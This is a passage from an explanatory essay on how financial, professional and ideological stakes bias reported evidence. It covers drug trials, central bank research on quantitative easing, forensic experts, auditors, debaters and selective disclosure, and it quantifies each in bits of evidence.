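The evidence from surgery is mixed. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2014), in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, list 11 earlier studies, of which five found a significant association between funding and outcome and six did not. The differences range from 86% favourable outcomes with industry funding and 24% without it in one orthopaedic sample to 35% with it and 51% without it in head and neck surgery.

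The type of research seems to matter. Of the 11 samples, the association appeared in four of the five that included every kind of study, but in only one of the six limited to controlled trials. Surgeons have more freedom to choose patients and comparisons in uncontrolled studies, so a financial stake may influence those results more. However, some of the negative findings are weak evidence of no effect. In one sample of 87 randomised trials, 81% of results were favourable with industry funding and 68% without. The ratio of 1.19 is not far below Cochrane's 1.27, but the sample was too small for it to be statistically significant.

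Bias can also be looked for in the results themselves. If researchers nudge their analyses until they reach statistical significance, too many p-values should fall just below 5%. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, looked for this pattern in the main outcomes that drug trials had reported to the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no such excess overall, but they did find a jump at the threshold for small companies in phase III, the large trials on which regulators base approval.

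Phase III trials were also significant more often than the earlier phase II trials. Companies tend to continue with drugs that did well in phase II, and this selection explains almost all of the excess for large sponsors but leaves part of it unexplained for small ones. Adda and colleagues therefore found little evidence that large companies distort the results they post. Their test doesn't cover results that a company never posts, or posts in the registry but keeps out of the journals, so it doesn't conflict with the psychiatric findings.

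### Economists and their employers

Central banks also evaluate their own policies. After the 2008 financial crisis, many of them bought large amounts of bonds to support the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE), and their staff then studied whether it had worked. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared 54 studies by central bank researchers and academics. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on economic output, but only half of the academic papers did. On average, the studies found that purchases worth 1% of GDP raised output by 0.24% at the peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported an effect about 0.15 percentage points higher than papers by academics.

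The same data contain some evidence about motive. Central bank authors who reported larger effects on output had better careers later. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank, with economist to senior economist counting as one rank. Managers at the German Bundesbank had publicly opposed QE, and papers with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic papers did, although this result is statistically weak. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said management always reviews research papers before release. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge the more innocent possibility that economists who believe in such policies choose to work at central banks.

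The size of the gap is in dispute. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, repeated the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates, and the gap shrank to less than half its original size and was no longer statistically significant. A reply, *Fifty shades of QE robust evidence*, objects that most of the extreme estimates come from much-cited central bank papers in respectable journals, which had helped to shape public opinion of the policy. Because a few papers produce much of the gap, it is weak evidence about a typical central bank economist. But a reader who combines the results in the literature will give those few papers a lot of weight.

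In research on fiscal multipliers, money seems to matter less than belief. These multipliers measure how much output rises for each extra dollar of government spending or tax cuts, and supporters of large government have reason to hope for a high figure. In *Biases in fiscal multiplier estimates*, Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues (2020) matched estimates from 104 studies to information about the authors. The estimates averaged 0.85. Economists with market-oriented views reported multipliers 0.10 to 0.21 lower than those who favoured government action. Authors from countries with higher public spending tended to report higher multipliers.

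Asatryan and colleagues see only weak support for a funding effect. Compared with studies without grants, those funded by national science agencies reported multipliers about 0.4 to 0.5 higher, and those funded by private foundations or research institutes reported multipliers nearly 0.4 lower. Grants from government ministries, which have the most obvious interest in a high multiplier, made no clear difference, and neither did working for a government institution. Asatryan and colleagues also note that funders may pick researchers whose earlier results they liked. The biases largely disappeared when a study's authors came from different countries. Such coauthors may correct each other, or economists with strong views may prefer to write alone.

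### Why an odds ratio is not a bias probability

None of these figures can stand in for u, the bias probability in Ioannidis's formula. Let F be the share of honest studies in some field that give favourable results. By Ioannidis's reasoning, the share among sponsored studies is S = F + u(1 − F). Rearranging gives:

u = (S − F) / (1 − F)

This requires both rates, but an odds ratio gives only a relation between them. For illustration, the table treats the odds ratio of 2.9 from the most cited trials as if it compared sponsored studies with honest ones, and shows the resulting u for different values of F. The last column gives the limit of 1/u in bits.

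| Favourable rate, honest studies (F) | Favourable rate, sponsored studies (S) | Implied u | Most that one favourable report can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.09 | 3.5 bits |
| 20% | 42% | 0.28 | 1.9 bits |
| 50% | 74% | 0.49 | 1.0 bit |
| 80% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.7 bits |

The same odds ratio can thus describe a moderate bias or one that makes favourable reports nearly uninformative. Even when both rates are known, the calculation is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. The QE papers would give F = 0.5 and S = 1, so u = 1, which would mean that a significant result from a central bank carries no information. That conclusion is too strong to rest on 54 papers, some of which used looser standards of significance than others.

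The psychiatric trials allow a better estimate of u because they hold the drugs constant. About 24% of all arms were significantly better than the others in their trial, slightly under half of the arms were sponsored, and sponsorship added 10 percentage points. That suggests rates of roughly 19% without sponsorship and 29% with it, which gives a u of about 0.13. For a study with a false positive rate of 0.05 and power of 0.8, a favourable report would be worth 2.3 bits instead of 4. This estimate of u is rough. It is too high if rival companies pushed the 19% down, and too low if academic researchers have their own bias towards favourable results.

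It is also an average over drugs that work and drugs that don't, but a reader mainly needs the u for drugs that don't, and the two can differ. If 90% of the drugs in a field work, about two thirds of the honest unfavourable results come from trials that missed a real effect, so the comparison mostly measures how often sponsors turn those results into favourable ones. A direct estimate would start from drugs that large independent trials later showed to be useless, and count how often earlier sponsored trials had favoured them.

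The formula also assumes that every study produces a report, so it does not account for hidden trials. Suppose a company runs four trials of a drug and publishes only a favourable one. If the drug is useless, the chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If it works, the chance is 99.8%. A reader who learns only that a favourable trial exists therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5.4, or 2.4 bits, even though every published number is correct. For a useless drug, hiding the other trials has the same effect as a u of 0.14.

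To work this out, the reader has to know that there were four trials, and published papers don't include that information. Knowing how the other three turned out would be even better. If all three were unfavourable, the four results together have a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, or −2.7 bits, and the drug probably does less than its one published trial suggests.

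## How can a stake change the number when nobody lies?

Some reporters shift their results without noticing, unlike a company that knowingly leaves three failed trials unpublished. They can do this in good faith because most analyses involve choices that competent people would make differently, and because people examine a result they dislike more closely than one they like. Psychologists call this uneven scrutiny motivated reasoning. A person's wishes influence how they look for and weigh evidence, even though they feel impartial.

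### Four honest answers from twenty patients

Suppose a researcher gives a drug to 20 patients. Twelve recover, five do not, and three drop out before the end. Half of patients like these recover without treatment, and the hypothesis is that the drug raises this to 70%. Each recovery multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.7/0.5, which adds 0.49 bits, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, which subtracts 0.74 bits.

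The researcher has to decide how to count the dropouts. It makes sense to count them as failures if they left because the drug wasn't helping, or to leave them out if they moved house. The researcher then learns that one of the five failures never took the pills. Keeping that patient in the analysis measures what happens when doctors prescribe the drug, while removing the patient measures what happens when people take it.

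| Treatment of the three dropouts | Patient who took no pills stays in | Patient who took no pills is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | −0.1 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Left out | 2.1 bits | 2.9 bits |

A competent statistician could defend any of these figures, which range from no evidence to a ratio of about 7 in favour of the drug. A researcher who hopes the drug works will probably wonder about those dropouts if the first result is −0.1 bits, but a first result of 2.9 bits would give them no reason to recheck the analysis.

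The bound on false evidence weakens when a reporter can pick among ratios after seeing them. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that any one ratio reaches k is at most 1/k, so the chance that the best of m ratios does is at most m/k. Choosing the best of four analyses can therefore inflate the evidence by up to 2 bits, and choosing the best of a thousand by up to about 10. A reader who knew m could subtract log₂ m bits, but often even the reporter doesn't know m, because it includes analyses they would have tried only if the first had disappointed them.

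Selective checking weakens the evidence even when every check is done correctly. Suppose a study has a false positive rate of 0.05 and power of 0.8, and that one time in five a mistake turns the result into a coin toss. If the researcher found and corrected every mistake, a favourable report would provide 4 bits of evidence. If the researcher rechecks only the disappointing results, the mistakes that produced favourable ones, in 10% of all studies, go uncorrected. The chance of a favourable report is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if it is false, so a favourable report provides only 2.5 bits. Ioannidis's formula gives the same two figures for a bias probability of u = 0.1.

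Each correction made the results more accurate, and checking nothing would have been slightly worse, at 2.4 bits. The loss comes from the checks the researcher saw no need to make.

### Experts who learn which side they are on

In American courts, psychologists who testify for the prosecution tend to rate sex offenders as more dangerous than defence psychologists do, even when both score the same person on the same test. This may only mean that lawyers hire experts who already favour their side, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. Testing this requires assigning experts to sides at random.

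In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested that question by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts first attended free training in two common tests, the Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R) and the Static-99, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. About three weeks later, they were paid $400 to score files for what they believed was a large legal case. A retired lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to half and as a defence lawyer to the other half. All the experts then scored the same three offenders. Only four of the 108 guessed that they were being deceived.

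The prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's did, on a scale where 30 out of 40 usually marks someone as dangerous. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, two experts in a research setting come within two points of each other 92% of the time. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, which ordinary disagreement should produce less than 3% of the time. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the prosecution's expert would score higher than the defence's in about 73% of pairs instead of 50%.

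Fifteen minutes with a lawyer is a weak stake compared with months on a case and the hope of being hired again. But these experts faced no cross-examination, so it is hard to say whether the effect in court is larger or smaller.

Some of the experts showed no bias, as the Association for Psychological Science notes in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. This variation makes the bias harder for a court to correct. If every prosecution expert added exactly three points, a judge could correct the score by subtracting three. When some add six and others add none, the judge can't tell from the score which kind of expert produced it. The experts can't tell who is biased either. When asked who was most prone to this bias, public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

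The gap was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to judgment. But experts must still choose which group of offenders to compare a score with, so two experts can agree on the score and still disagree on the risk. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, a summary from Palo Alto University, describes a survey of 109 experts by Chevalier and colleagues. Experts who worked for the prosecution were much more likely to use figures from a high-risk group, which make the same score look more alarming. Nobody assigned these experts to a side, so lawyers' hiring choices could explain the difference.

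### Auditors, agents and debaters

Auditors work for the companies whose accounts they check. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the effect of this conflict of interest "moral seduction", because professionals often don't realise how far such a conflict has compromised them.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21%. If the investor's auditors are the honest benchmark, u = (0.29 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about 0.1.

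The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Still, a few words on a page produced it, even though the auditors had no real client to please. The auditors were also unusually wary. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment, with members of the public, tested whether people can set a bias aside when they are paid to. In groups of four, participants played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents gave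 an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

Moore and colleagues had varied how the agents were paid. Some got a share of the client's gains, some could hope for further business and some got a flat $9. This made no detectable difference to the private valuations, though with 56 agents across three pay schemes the experiment could have missed a moderate one. In a third experiment every agent got the flat fee, so none had anything to gain from a high or low price. Taking a side was still enough to produce a $5 million gap.

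The agents knew that they might be biased, but not by how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, and 25% of them were.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) recount bargaining experiments from the 1990s in which Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had people argue a randomly chosen side of a legal case. The participants came to see the evidence as favouring their side, which made them less willing to compromise. To test whether the same thing happens to skilled people outside the laboratory, Schwardmann and his colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries, who argued 19 motions at four international tournaments. Organisers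 there assign debaters to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare.

Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For the motion on free movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Both kinds of estimate leaned towards the debater's assigned side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A third measure, how the debaters divided money between charities, showed only weak signs of the same shift.

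Schwardmann and colleagues paid people for their estimates using a proper scoring rule, but raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce the bias. An hour of debate did not clearly reduce it either, although the debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterwards. A scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't correct beliefs that have already shifted.

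The effect was about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Laboratory researchers may choose more divisive topics, or journals may prefer large effects. In either case, the gap between the buyers' and sellers' agents would be larger than we should expect among professionals. More experienced and successful debaters shifted their beliefs about facts less, but their confidence in their side shifted just as much.

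Part of the explanation is that debaters prepared by thinking of arguments for their own side and then seem to have forgotten that they had searched unevenly. Believing their case was also useful, since debaters whose views happened to match their assigned side received higher marks from the judges.

### Researchers with a cause

Experimenters can randomise whether a result suits the scientist judging it, though they can't randomise the scientist's politics or loyalty to a theory. In 1975, Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that the activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological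 bias in the production of research findings*, cite this study and a recent Norwegian one with a similar result.

They asked whether ideology also affects the results that scientists produce. They drew on an earlier project in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Each team reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as it thought best.

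The teams reported 1,253 models. In the lowest tenth of the estimates, each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population cut support for the programmes by 7 points or more. In the highest tenth, it raised support by 5 points or more.

Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau put the gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams at 8.5 points. They traced 68% of it to combinations of five choices:

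- whether to merge the survey's questions about jobs, health care and so on into one measure
- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the net number arriving each year
- whether to use a statistical model with separate levels for countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single choice mattered much. Other researchers in the project had also rated the designs without knowing which team each came from or what that team had found. They gave lower ratings to teams at both ends of the political range than to moderate teams.

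Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduce these numbers but reject the conclusion. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams with others in the same category. Borjas and Breznau's categories left four teams with no comparison group, so those teams' 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis, dropped out of the calculation of the ideology effect. Auspurg and Brüderl call this a coding error. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper Breznau co-wrote on the same data.

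The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports results from 84 models. The effect was significant in three of them, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that their conclusions need no correction. A preprint of the reply adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which might suggest a bias of their own. That would be a good reason to discount an announcement without evidence that a study had failed a check. But people have little reason to publish a check that finds nothing wrong, so a run of failures is less suspicious than it looks. The data and code are also public here, so readers can settle the matter without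 relying on anyone's record.

The evidence for an effect of ideology is now weak. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* show a significant link between a team's ideology and its average estimate only after adjustment for discipline. The link appears under three ways of coding discipline, which partly answers the objection that it depends on one. Without any adjustment, pro-immigration teams were about 12 percentage points less likely than the rest to report a large and significant negative effect. However, this was one of several outcomes that Borjas and Breznau examined, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory. Only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration.

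It isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration should want. A reader points out in a comment on the blog post that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state.

Nobody disputes that the estimates varied widely. Teams with no money at stake analyzed the same data and got answers that differed in sign, so there is plenty of room for a stake to influence the result. The dispute over the ideology effect is another example. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found the effect in 88% of them, at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 96% of theirs. Running many models is meant to keep analysts from picking a convenient one, but they still have to choose which models to run.

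### Is a conviction a conflict of interest?

In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled against the plaintiff in a lifelong smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to their research. Many journals take the milder view that non-financial interests can also bias authors. One survey found that 57% of core clinical journals ask authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict. Ioannidis also counted such interests as conflicts.

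Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, consider this a mistake. Bero had earlier led the comparison of statin trials in which results favored whichever company was paying, and the article argues that discussing beliefs and ambitions distracts from financial interests. It proposes three rules of thumb for recognizing a conflict of interest: a person could in principle get rid of it, it biases results in a consistent direction, and its influence can reach far beyond one person.

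Shares in a drug company fit all three criteria. Researchers can sell the shares but can't give up their training or their convictions. A scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. One person's views affect only that person's work, whereas a sponsor can spread its view across a whole field. Bero and Grundy accept that some personal relationships are conflicts, such as that between a reviewer and a former student.

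Bero and Grundy also have evidence that the broader definition of conflict of interest invites abuse. In an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had to step aside for supporting a drug. Bero and Grundy would prefer that members state their positions openly and that committees include people with opposing views.

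That is sensible advice for choosing a committee, but it doesn't help a reader decide how far to trust a report, because u is the same whether or not the researcher could have sold the stake. The direction of the bias is unpredictable only when the stake is ambition in general. Someone who has defended a theory for twenty years would plainly like it to be true, and economists' views about government were correlated with the size of the multipliers they reported.

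Bero and Grundy's point about reach matters more to such a reader, because a bias shared by many reporters destroys far more evidence than separate biases do. But researchers in the same field can share convictions as well as sponsors. Of the 158 researchers who studied immigration, nearly half strongly favoured relaxing the law and fewer than 8% strongly favoured tightening it. If convictions bias results in a field like that, most replication attempts will come from people with the same bias.

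## What can be learned from advocates who tell the truth but choose what to show?

A reporter with a stake, such as a lawyer, a salesman or a drug company, can also mislead people on purpose without saying anything false, by leaving out the findings that hurt their case. Filtered evidence is true evidence that someone chose to show because of the side it supports. Its effective likelihood ratio depends on what else the advocate could have shown, which readers usually can't see.

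### The clever arguer

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but not to leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. If the buyer adds up the bits of evidence from every sign the arguer mentions, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the buyer believe anything.

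Yudkowsky answers that the buyer should treat the arguer's statement as the evidence, much as Alice did with Bert's. In his example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Each head is one bit of evidence that the coin is biased toward heads, and each tail is one bit against. Somebody tosses the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. The report's value as evidence depends on how the speaker chose those three tosses.

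| The speaker's rule | Evidence for the heads-biased coin | Probability of heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tosses 4, 6 and 9 in advance and would have reported tails too | 3 bits | 89% |
| Reports three heads at random, if there are at least three | 0.5 bits | 59% |
| Reports the first three heads | −3 bits | 11% |
| Reports every head | −4 bits | 6% |

Working out what a speaker's rule for choosing statements implies can be extremely hard. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, a post on LessWrong, that this is true even if the listener can easily predict the speaker's next statement. Demski's listener believes that the speaker is honest and considers every rule a computer could use. Roughly, the listener must then rule out any rule that would eventually lead the speaker to contradict themselves, and no program can identify all such rules. This is a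 limit on ideal reasoning about speakers who might say anything. A reader of drug trials has an easier problem, because a sponsor's rule is usually simple, but still has to know how many trials there were.

### One success out of how many?

A success is weaker evidence when the sponsor had several chances to get one, as with the company that hid three of its four trials. If a sponsor runs five trials, each with α = 0.05 and power 0.8, and reports one success if it gets any, the likelihood ratio is about 4.4 (2.1 bits), compared with 16 (4 bits) for a single honest trial. With twenty trials, a useless drug produces at least one success 64% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.6 with twenty trials and 1.006 with a hundred.

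An advocate's argument deserves some weight even if the advocate would have argued for the same conclusion anyway, because good arguments are usually harder to find for false claims. It would deserve none if the advocate could always find an equally good argument. A landlord with a damp flat can praise the view, but will struggle to produce a surveyor's report that the walls are dry. Readers can weigh the argument by comparing it with the best one they would expect the advocate to find if the claim were false. If the landlord can offer nothing better than the view, readers have reason to suspect that the walls are damp.

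The same reasoning can turn a favourable trial into evidence against a drug. Suppose readers know that the sponsor ran five trials and would show every success. One success then means that there were also four failures. The likelihood ratio is:

(5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴) / (5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.03

That is −5 bits. The success adds 4 bits and each silence takes away about 2.2.

| Successes shown | Bits at face value | Bits if readers know there were five trials |
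|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −11.2 |
| 1 | 4 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 20.0 |

So if a sponsor reports one success from five trials, that report provides 2.1 bits of evidence if the sponsor never shows more than one success, and −5 bits if the sponsor shows every success.

Yudkowsky warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. People who are annoyed by an opponent's argument have probably followed the dispute for some time and already know the best evidence for their own side, so they have no reason to assume that the opponent is hiding more. For them, "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence". Selective evidence is most likely to mislead people who are new to a question and hear only one side.

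### How silence can force disclosure

A sponsor has little to gain from hiding any of the five trials if readers know about all of them. Economists call the reason "unravelling". Suppose the sponsor can prove the result of any trial and wants readers to think as well of the drug as possible.

1. A sponsor with five successes shows all of them.
2. Readers infer that a sponsor who holds something back has at most four. A sponsor with exactly four successes doesn't want readers to confuse it with sponsors who have fewer, so it reveals the full record, including the failure.
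3. Now anyone who holds something back has at most three successes, so a sponsor with three reveals everything too.
4. The argument continues down to a sponsor with no successes, who gains nothing by staying silent because readers already assume the worst.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version. A seller has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer uses the seller's report to estimate the product's quality and decide how much to buy. Since the seller could always show everything, the report it chooses must lead to an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates must have the same average as the true qualities, however much sellers reveal. Estimates that are never lower than under full disclosure and have the same average can't ever be higher, so the buyer ends up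 with the estimate that the full data would have given.

One interested reporter may therefore be enough, but only for a well-prepared reader. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) argues that the reader must think strategically and know both which facts matter and what the reporter wants. The reporter must also be able to prove the facts cheaply. If proof is expensive, an honest reporter may stay silent to save money, and a reader who assumes the worst will be wrong.

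The most demanding assumption is that readers can tell when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying sellers who have an unknown number of data points, but doesn't do so himself.

Hidden trials create this problem. Suppose half of all sponsors run one trial and half run five, and all of them show their successes and hide their failures. A reader who sees a single success can't tell which kind of sponsor it came from. Averaging over the two kinds gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2, or 1.7 bits. That is too high for a sponsor with four hidden failures, whose full record is worth −5 bits. It is too low for a sponsor who ran only one trial, because that success should be worth 4 bits, but the sponsor can't prove that there were no other trials. Sceptical readers can't solve this by counting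 every missing trial as a failure, since they don't know how many are missing. *The Whole Truth?* (Janssen, 2018) cites an estimate that nearly half of the trials of medical treatments in current use are unpublished. A complete public register would let readers see how many trials each sponsor ran.

People may also keep quiet about good news. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2005) consider a sender whose audience has some information of its own. The weakest people who can claim an achievement have the most to gain from mentioning it, so mentioning it can make someone look weak. Harbaugh and To test this by looking at when academics use the titles "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. Leaving out the title doesn't always mean that someone lacks a doctorate.

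### Why selection can help the reader

Candidates for the agrégation, a French examination for teachers, draw two subjects at random and choose which one to present. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that examiners can learn more this way than by assigning a subject, even though the choice lets candidates hide a weakness.

Suppose a drug's sponsor runs two trials and shows only the better result, and the reader knows this. A useless drug gets a favourable result 9.75% of the time instead of 5%, but an effective drug fails to get one only 4% of the time instead of 20%. A reader who starts at even odds, and believes the drug works only after seeing a favourable result, is wrong 6.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a single random trial.

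| Trials from which the sponsor picks the best | Value of a success | Value of no success | Reader's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 bits | −2.2 bits | 12.5% |
| 2 | 3.3 bits | −4.5 bits | 6.9% |
| 5 | 2.1 bits | −11.2 bits | 11.3% |
| 20 | 0.6 bits | −45.0 bits | 32.1% |

The more trials the sponsor can choose from, the weaker a success is as evidence that the drug works, and the stronger the lack of one is as evidence that it doesn't. When the sponsor chooses from up to five trials, this reader does better than with one random trial. With twenty, useless drugs succeed so often that the reader does much worse. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If approving a useless drug is four times as bad as rejecting a useful one, one random trial is a more useful guide than the better of two.

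When results are measurements rather than just successes or failures, the effect of selection depends on how the random errors are distributed. Suppose each result is the true effect plus an error, and the sponsor shows the highest of several results. A reader who knows how many results there were can subtract the average exaggeration, but will still be uncertain how large the exaggeration was this time.

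If the errors follow the normal bell curve, very large ones are rare and the highest of several results is fairly predictable. The highest of five has 45% of the variance of a single random result, so it is slightly more precise than the average of two. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the highest of five has 46% more variance than a single result. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that giving the sponsor more results to choose from always helps the reader if the errors are normal and always hurts the reader if they are exponential. In the normal case, the reader would learn the true effect exactly if the sponsor could choose from an unlimited number of results.

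They also show that choosing the highest result and choosing the lowest can't both be worse for the reader than choosing at random. Suppose somebody draws two results and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower. If the reader doesn't know how the coin landed, this is the same as seeing one random result. Learning how it landed can't make the reader worse off, so one of the two kinds of selection must be at least as good as choosing at random.

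These results are less comforting for readers of journals. The reader has to know, or correctly work out, how many results the sponsor chose from. The kind of selection matters too. With normal errors, showing the highest result helps the reader, but hiding every result below a fixed cutoff hurts the reader. A journal that accepts only significant results is closer to applying a cutoff.

Researchers can also select patients or places before a trial begins. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes 111 trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States. The company behind the programme tended to start at sites where the programme worked well, and the effects declined at later sites. The paper also cites evidence that some medical researchers held sealed envelopes up to the light to find out which treatment the next patient would get. Reported effects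 were about 40% larger in trials that did not properly conceal this information than in trials that did.

In a simplified model, a reader who needs strong evidence before accepting a treatment loses if the researcher selects the site or chooses which results to report. But the same reader gains if the researcher puts the healthiest patients in the treatment group, because the reader then knows something about how those patients would have done without treatment and can allow for it. This helps only readers who realise what the researcher did, since anyone who believes the trial was properly randomised will credit the treatment with the patients' good health.

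### Do people discount selected evidence enough?

Degan, Li and Xie (2019) ran a laboratory experiment in Montreal on the choice of site, reported in a paper also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*. Each of two bins held 50 balls, all red or all blue with equal probability. A project was worth one point for every red ball in the two bins. One player, the researcher, secretly saw the colour of one bin and then chose which bin to reveal. The other player, the evaluator, saw the revealed bin's colour and either accepted the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points.

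Researchers earned points only if the evaluator accepted. Their best strategy was to reveal the bin they had seen if it was red, and otherwise to reveal the other one without knowing its color. They did this 84% of the time. An evaluator who expects this strategy should value the project at 67 points after seeing red and 0 after seeing blue, because the researcher would show blue only if both bins were blue. If the researcher had chosen blindly, the project would be worth 75 points on average after red and 25 after blue.

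In two situations, evaluators should accept a choice made blindly and reject one made selectively. The evaluators adjusted in the right direction, but much too little.

| What the evaluator saw | Fixed sum | Accepted a blind choice | Accepted a selected choice | Accepted when a computer selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 points | 51% | 46% | 46% |
| Blue | 10 points | 60% | 43% | 37% |

In the sessions with a computer, which always followed the researcher's best strategy, evaluators accepted blind choices more often, 65% of the time after red and 88% after blue. They therefore adjusted more than they did with human researchers. Some evaluators facing humans may have doubted that the researcher would use the information so shrewdly.

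Evaluators nonetheless earned more with selection than without it when the fixed sum was 10 or 40 points, as the theory predicts, and slightly less when it was 70. The theory also predicts that researchers would lose from selection at 10 and 70 if evaluators fully allowed for it, but they broke even at 10 and gained at 70. Degan and colleagues had only 36 evaluators, all of whom played the blind version first, and when the fixed sum was 70, a mistake lost them few points because the project was worth either 67 or 75. The experiment still gives reason for caution about unravelling, which requires readers to be far more suspicious than most of these evaluators were.

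### Do rival advocates reveal the rest?

Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing both sides. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and for any piece of evidence, one of the two will have a motive to present it. In the five-trial example, a rival with access to the sponsor's files would reveal the four failures. Readers would then arrive at −5 bits without needing to know in advance how many trials there were or to suspect anyone.

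Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between rivals whose interests are sufficiently opposed can reduce or even remove the reader's need for background knowledge and strategic thinking. Without enough opposition, competition generally isn't enough for a naive or poorly informed reader. Its success depends mainly on whether, for every fact that matters, someone who can prove it also wants it known.

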